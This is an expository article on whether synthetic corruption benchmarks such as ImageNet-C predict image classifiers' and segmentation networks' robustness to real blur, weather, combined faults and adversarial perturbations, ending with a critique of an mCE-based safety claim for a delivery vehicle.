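Across the ten networks they compared, error on synthetic blur has a rank correlation of about 0.94 with error on real blur. Clean error has a rank correlation of about 0.47 with error on real blur, so the synthetic test adds a lot of information beyond clean error here. DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error on real blur, even though its clean error was slightly higher than the ordinary network's.

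The size of the improvement carries over less well. DeepAugment with AugMix cut error by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, each real-blur score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the four networks between 54.2% and 54.8% are effectively tied.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a good proxy for real corruptions in general. Their photographs support this for blur, but they had no comparable photographs with fog, snow or sensor noise.

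Taori and colleagues tested the same ResNet-50, and its results help explain the disagreement with them. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix raised its average accuracy under corruption from 41.6% to 58.3%, but improved its position relative to the ImageNetV2 trend by only 0.7 points. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of objects, its error fell from 63.9% to 53.2%. The training seems to help when textures and fine detail change, as they do in blurred images and paintings but much less in ImageNetV2.

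Better handling of noise and blur does not help with every change to photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in North America. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 27.2% on new pictures of the same kind, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera and 56.7% on pictures from France, where the shops look different. DeepAugment, which improves handling of noise and blur, raised the error in France slightly, to 59.1%.

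They also tested real occlusion, using pictures of clothes. A network trained on moderately covered clothes scored 77.6 out of 100 on similar pictures and 41.2 on heavily covered ones. Erasing random rectangles from the training pictures raised these scores to 78.9 and 42.6, so the benefit was about the same for both.

Two other test sets are closer to everyday camera faults. VizWiz-Classification consists of photographs taken by blind people, who can't check the framing or focus by eye, so one picture may have several faults at once. ImageNet-ES varies the lighting and camera settings under controlled conditions, which makes it easier to trace an error to its cause. A developer of a phone app for blind users would learn more from VizWiz-Classification, while a camera engineer would learn more from ImageNet-ES.

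### Real fog, rain, snow and darkness

For bad weather, the closest evidence comes from semantic segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel of a street scene as, for example, road, car or person. Yang and colleagues evaluated a training method that keeps the steadier half of a network's first-stage filters and replaces the other half with rearranged copies of the filters it kept. They tested it on Cityscapes-C, which adds synthetic corruptions to street scenes, and on ACDC, which contains real scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night. Scores are the mean overlap between predicted and true regions, as a percentage.

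| Network | Cityscapes-C, before | Gain | ACDC, before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 40.8 | +6.3 | 47.1 | −0.2 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 36.2 | +3.0 | 43.0 | +0.1 |
| DANet | 34.5 | +4.0 | 40.1 | +0.1 |
| PSPNet | 34.3 | +3.5 | 39.2 | +1.6 |
| CCNet | 34.0 | +4.0 | 41.5 | −0.3 |
| GCNet | 33.1 | +3.5 | 36.3 | +3.8 |

The average gain was 4.1 points on synthetic corruptions and 0.9 points in real bad weather. Two networks account for nearly all of the gain in real weather. Mask2Former, which gained the most on synthetic corruptions, did not improve in real weather.

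The synthetic scores do better at ranking the networks before the new training, with a rank correlation of 0.83 with ACDC. Accuracy on clear street scenes has a higher correlation, 0.94. Six networks are too few to show that this difference is real, but the synthetic test adds no visible information here about which network to choose. Cityscapes-C also includes noise and compression, so a score based only on its weather corruptions might predict better.

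The bad-weather score averages results from very different conditions. DeepLabV3+ scored 63.3 in fog and 13.3 at night. With the new training, CCNet's score rose from 8.7 to 13.9 at night but fell from 49.9 to 44.5 in rain. Its average changed only slightly because these two large changes were in opposite directions.

### More realistic corruptions

One way to improve the prediction is to make synthetic corruptions behave more like real ones. The fog in ImageNet-C takes no account of distance, whereas real fog hides distant things more. A standard formula for the brightness of a point at distance d is

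$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

where J is its brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and β is the fog's density. If β is 0.03 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and a car 100 metres away keeps 5%. A benchmark called 3D Common Corruptions estimates the depth of each part of a picture and uses it for effects such as fog and focus. A picture can then have a sharp cyclist in front of a blurred street, which uniform blur can't produce.

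This realism hardly changes the ranking of the convolutional networks that Yang and colleagues tested. Before their new training, the eleven networks ranked in the same order on ImageNet-C and its 3D counterpart, apart from one tie, and in a very similar order by clean accuracy. In a smaller test with 100 classes, the gap between EfficientFormer-L1 and ViT-Tiny was wider on the 3D corruptions, with mCEs of 65.2 and 78.2, than on the ordinary ones, with 73.7 and 76.2. The 3D version is therefore worth running when the candidates have different designs, although it still lacks real photographs.

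Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, label existing corruptions by source and visible effect without changing them. The source is the environment, the sensor and optics, the image-processing software, or the transfer of data through the system. The eleven effects include noise, blur, occlusion and compression. Motion blur, an out-of-focus lens and excessive smoothing by software can look alike but have different causes, so a network that handles one may fail on another. The labels make it easy to see gaps in a test, such as when it contains plenty of blur but none caused by movement.

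They also measure how strong each severity level is. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{mean squared pixel change}}$$

so a lower number means a stronger change. The table gives some of their results, in decibels, for ImageNet-C's corruptions applied to another photograph collection.

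| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

Elastic distortion changes the pixels less at severity 3 than at severity 1, so the error curve may dip at severity 3 for reasons unrelated to the network. Clipping reduces the pixel changes from Gaussian noise. At severity 5, σ is 0.38, but 10.6 decibels corresponds to a typical change of only 0.29.

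PSNR measures how much a corruption changes the pixels, not how hard the picture is to recognise. Fog at severity 1 changes the pixels more than Gaussian noise at severity 3, but most objects are still easy to recognise in mild fog. LPIPS compares the features that a trained network extracts from the clean and corrupted pictures, and a higher score means they differ more. It is 0.21 for the fog and 0.51 for the noise. Becker and colleagues use these measures to describe how strong a corruption is and don't claim that they predict errors. All of the measures need a clean copy of the same picture, so they can't be used on a photograph taken in a real storm.

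### What an average hides

Someone who expects a particular fault should look at the score for that fault. Laugros and colleagues grouped 40 corruptions by how much training on one helps with another. Write G(a→b) for the gain on corruption b after training on corruption a, measured in the share of clean accuracy that the network keeps. The overlap between the two is

$$O_{a,b}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{G(a\to b)}{G(b\to b)}+\frac{G(b\to a)}{G(a\to a)}\right)\right\}$$

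Suppose that under blur, training on blur adds 20 points and training on noise adds 5, while under noise, training on noise adds 30 points and training on blur adds 3. The overlap between noise and blur is then the average of 5/20 and 3/30, or about 0.18. Corruptions with similar patterns of overlap fell into six groups, most of which have an obvious theme, such as blur, lighting or colour.

They then measured the accuracy drops of 21 other networks. The average correlation between these drops was 0.67 for two corruptions from the same group, but only 0.10 for two from different groups. A good result on defocus blur therefore helps predict how well a network handles other blurs, but is almost no help in predicting how it handles a change of colour. A benchmark with ten blurs and one colour change mostly measures robustness to blur.

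Jung and colleagues tested 6,466 small networks that differed only in design, and the same problem appeared. For most pairs of corruptions at severity 3 of CIFAR-10-C, the networks' rankings were uncorrelated, so knowing which of two networks is better on one corruption usually doesn't help predict which is better on another. The training images were only randomly flipped and cropped, so differences in exposure to the corruptions can't explain this.

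Adversarial training is a particularly clear example of how a network can have good average accuracy but low accuracy on some corruptions. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks against attacks of increasing strength and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. Strength is the largest permitted change to a pixel value, in units of 1/255. The table gives percentage accuracy.

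| Training strength | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | All 19 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 73.2 | 57.7 | 66.0 |
| 1 | 80.6 | 75.6 | 59.2 | 81.8 |
| 2 | 84.1 | 70.6 | 53.9 | 82.0 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 65.0 | 48.8 | 80.2 |
| 8 | 79.3 | 58.5 | 42.5 | 75.5 |

Strength 2 has the best average and raises accuracy on Gaussian noise by 33 points, but it does worse than ordinary training on fog and contrast. A developer who picked it over strength 1 for its average would gain 0.2 points on average and lose 5 on fog.

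The measured gain over ordinary training is probably too large. The ordinary network trained for 50 epochs and the others for 200. Under the listed schedule, the ordinary network stopped before the first cut in learning rate, at epoch 75, which usually improves accuracy a good deal. It reached only 85.6% on clean pictures. With full training it would probably have done better in fog too, so adversarial training may reduce accuracy on fog and contrast by more than the table suggests. Comparing the adversarially trained networks with each other is fairer. From strength 1 to strength 8, accuracy in Gaussian noise barely changes, while accuracy falls by about 17 points on both fog and contrast.

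On ImageNet, adversarial training can raise error on clean images and on almost every type of corruption. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it raised a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 94.0. The corruption error rose from 66 to 118 for fog and from 71 to 111 for contrast, both worse than AlexNet, and from 80 to 91 for Gaussian noise. Much of the increase comes from the error on clean images, which nearly doubled to 46.2%. Corruption added about 34 points to the mCE, compared with 46 for the ordinary network, so the adversarially trained network would seem more robust if judged only by the added error.

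### Attacks

A good average score on corruptions does not guarantee robustness to adversarial perturbations, even for networks trained on far more data. Taori and colleagues tested ResNeXt-101 networks pretrained on about a billion Instagram images and then trained on ImageNet. These networks differ in width but have the same number of layers, which makes the comparison of size unusually clean. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 2 of 255 steps, or changed the whole image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. The table gives accuracy in percent.

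| Training pictures | Channels per group | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 8 | 79.3 | 49.7 | 25.4 |
| Instagram and ImageNet | 8 | 82.7 | 60.8 | 30.1 |
| Instagram and ImageNet | 16 | 84.2 | 63.2 | 29.2 |
| Instagram and ImageNet | 32 | 85.1 | 64.8 | 24.4 |
| Instagram and ImageNet | 48 | 85.4 | 65.5 | 24.1 |

The extra data raised accuracy under corruption by 11 points and accuracy under attack by 5. Making the network wider then raised accuracy under corruption by another 5 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 6, so these four networks rank in opposite orders on the two tests. If extra width made a network's representation robust to every kind of disturbance, both accuracies should have risen.

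A model can also score lower under corruption than under attack. A ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise scored 41% under corruption and about 64% under attack. The attack scores overstate worst-case accuracy because they are averages over several weak attacks, and a stronger search would find more errors.

Sensitivity measured on clean pictures is also a limited predictor of how networks handle deliberate attacks. Jung and colleagues calculated how steeply each network's output changes at the test pictures. This predicted the networks' ranking well under the smallest attacks but not under larger ones, because the slope at a picture is a poor guide to the network's behavior farther away. Anyone who expects deliberate attacks needs to test the actual model against attacks, with a size limit that matches what the attacker could do.

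### Corruptions in combination

Real faults often occur together, and their combined effect can be worse than the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example of a flat boundary and a margin of 0.2, camera noise with σ = 0.1 gives an error rate of 2.3%. If the light is halved and the camera adds no noise, doubling the brightness afterwards restores the picture and the error rate stays at zero. With noise, doubling the brightness also doubles σ to 0.2, and the error rate rises to 15.9%, compared with the 2.3% or so we would have expected from separate tests of dim light and noise.

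The order in which corruptions are applied also matters. In a camera, the lens blurs the picture before the sensor adds noise. If a tester adds the noise first and then blurs the image by averaging each pixel with three neighbours, the strength of the noise halves, and the test is easier than the real condition. Becker and colleagues recommend recording the order of the steps, though their main experiments use one degradation at a time.

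Nobody can test every combination of corruptions. ImageNet-C's 15 types form 105 pairs, and with five severities for each member that makes 2,625 conditions, even ignoring the order in which the corruptions are applied. It makes more sense to choose combinations based on the intended use. A road camera, for example, needs tests of rain at night and of fog with a dirty lens. Yang and colleagues' training method improved an object detector's score by 1.6 points in rainy night scenes but only 0.4 in rainy scenes at dusk, so even similar combinations may need separate tests.

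### Confidence and answers in words

The mCE counts low-confidence and high-confidence errors equally, so one classifier can be much safer to use than another with the same mCE. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 80% of foggy pictures. The first gives every wrong answer a confidence below 50% and every right answer a higher one, so the system can pass the low-confidence pictures to a person. The second gives all its answers a confidence above 95%, so nobody is warned about the wrong ones.

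Confidence can be checked by grouping the corrupted pictures by confidence and calculating the accuracy of each group. If answers with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time in fog, the confidence is misleading in fog, even if it was accurate on clear pictures. Jung and colleagues recorded the average confidence of every network in all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. The average alone isn't enough, because a network could have 80% accuracy and 80% confidence on every picture, and its confidence wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their database also includes confusion matrices, which count how often a network mistakes each class for each other class. These counts are useful because confusing two kinds of lorry is a different problem from confusing a pedestrian with a shadow.

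Prediction is harder still for multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, because the mCE of the image-processing part doesn't determine how the whole model will answer. In the bird test described earlier, InternVL3 lost far less accuracy to noise on multiple-choice questions than with a linear classifier on its image features. On multiple choice, it may have relied on the wording of the choices, which the tester can check by asking the same questions with a blank picture. If accuracy hardly drops, the original test wasn't measuring how well the model copes with noise. The prompt and answer format should match the intended use, since a model that does well on multiple choice may still invent details in a free description.

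### "Our model has an mCE of 30, so it is safe in bad weather"

Suppose a company cites an mCE of 30 to claim that a classifier is safe for reading the scene in front of a delivery vehicle. Given AlexNet's average error of 78.9%, that score means the model is wrong on roughly 24% of the corrupted pictures. This is a good result for a thousand-class benchmark, but it is not evidence that the classifier is safe.

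Only four of the 15 scored types belong to the weather group, and none of them is rain or darkness. The weather scores could also be much worse than the mCE of 30. If the four weather types averaged 60 and the other eleven averaged 19, the mCE would still be about 30. The company can show whether this is the case by publishing the errors for each type and severity.

The company should also report the model's error on clean images and whether the training images included similar corruptions. If the model adapts during the test, the company needs to show that the model still works when the weather changes from minute to minute.

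None of this replaces photographs of real weather, since the results on ACDC show that a method can gain 6 points on synthetic corruptions and nothing on real scenes. The company needs labelled pictures from the vehicle's own cameras in rain, snow, fog and darkness, including combinations such as rain at night and drops on the lens, and a separate score for each condition. It also needs the same vehicle's score in clear weather to measure how much of the error the weather causes.

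The number of pictures the company needs depends on the claim. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in snow is below one in a thousand, it needs about 3,000 independent pictures without a single error. Three thousand frames from one snowy drive aren't independent, because most show nearly the same scene, so the pictures need to come from many drives, places and storms.

Finally, safety depends on how the vehicle responds when the model is wrong. The company has to show which mistakes matter, whether the model's confidence falls when it makes them, and whether the vehicle then slows down or stops in time. Until it has this evidence, the mCE of 30 is a reason to include the model in road trials with a driver who can take over. The company would also need a separate attack test if it claimed protection against tampering, because snow isn't chosen to exploit the model's weak points.
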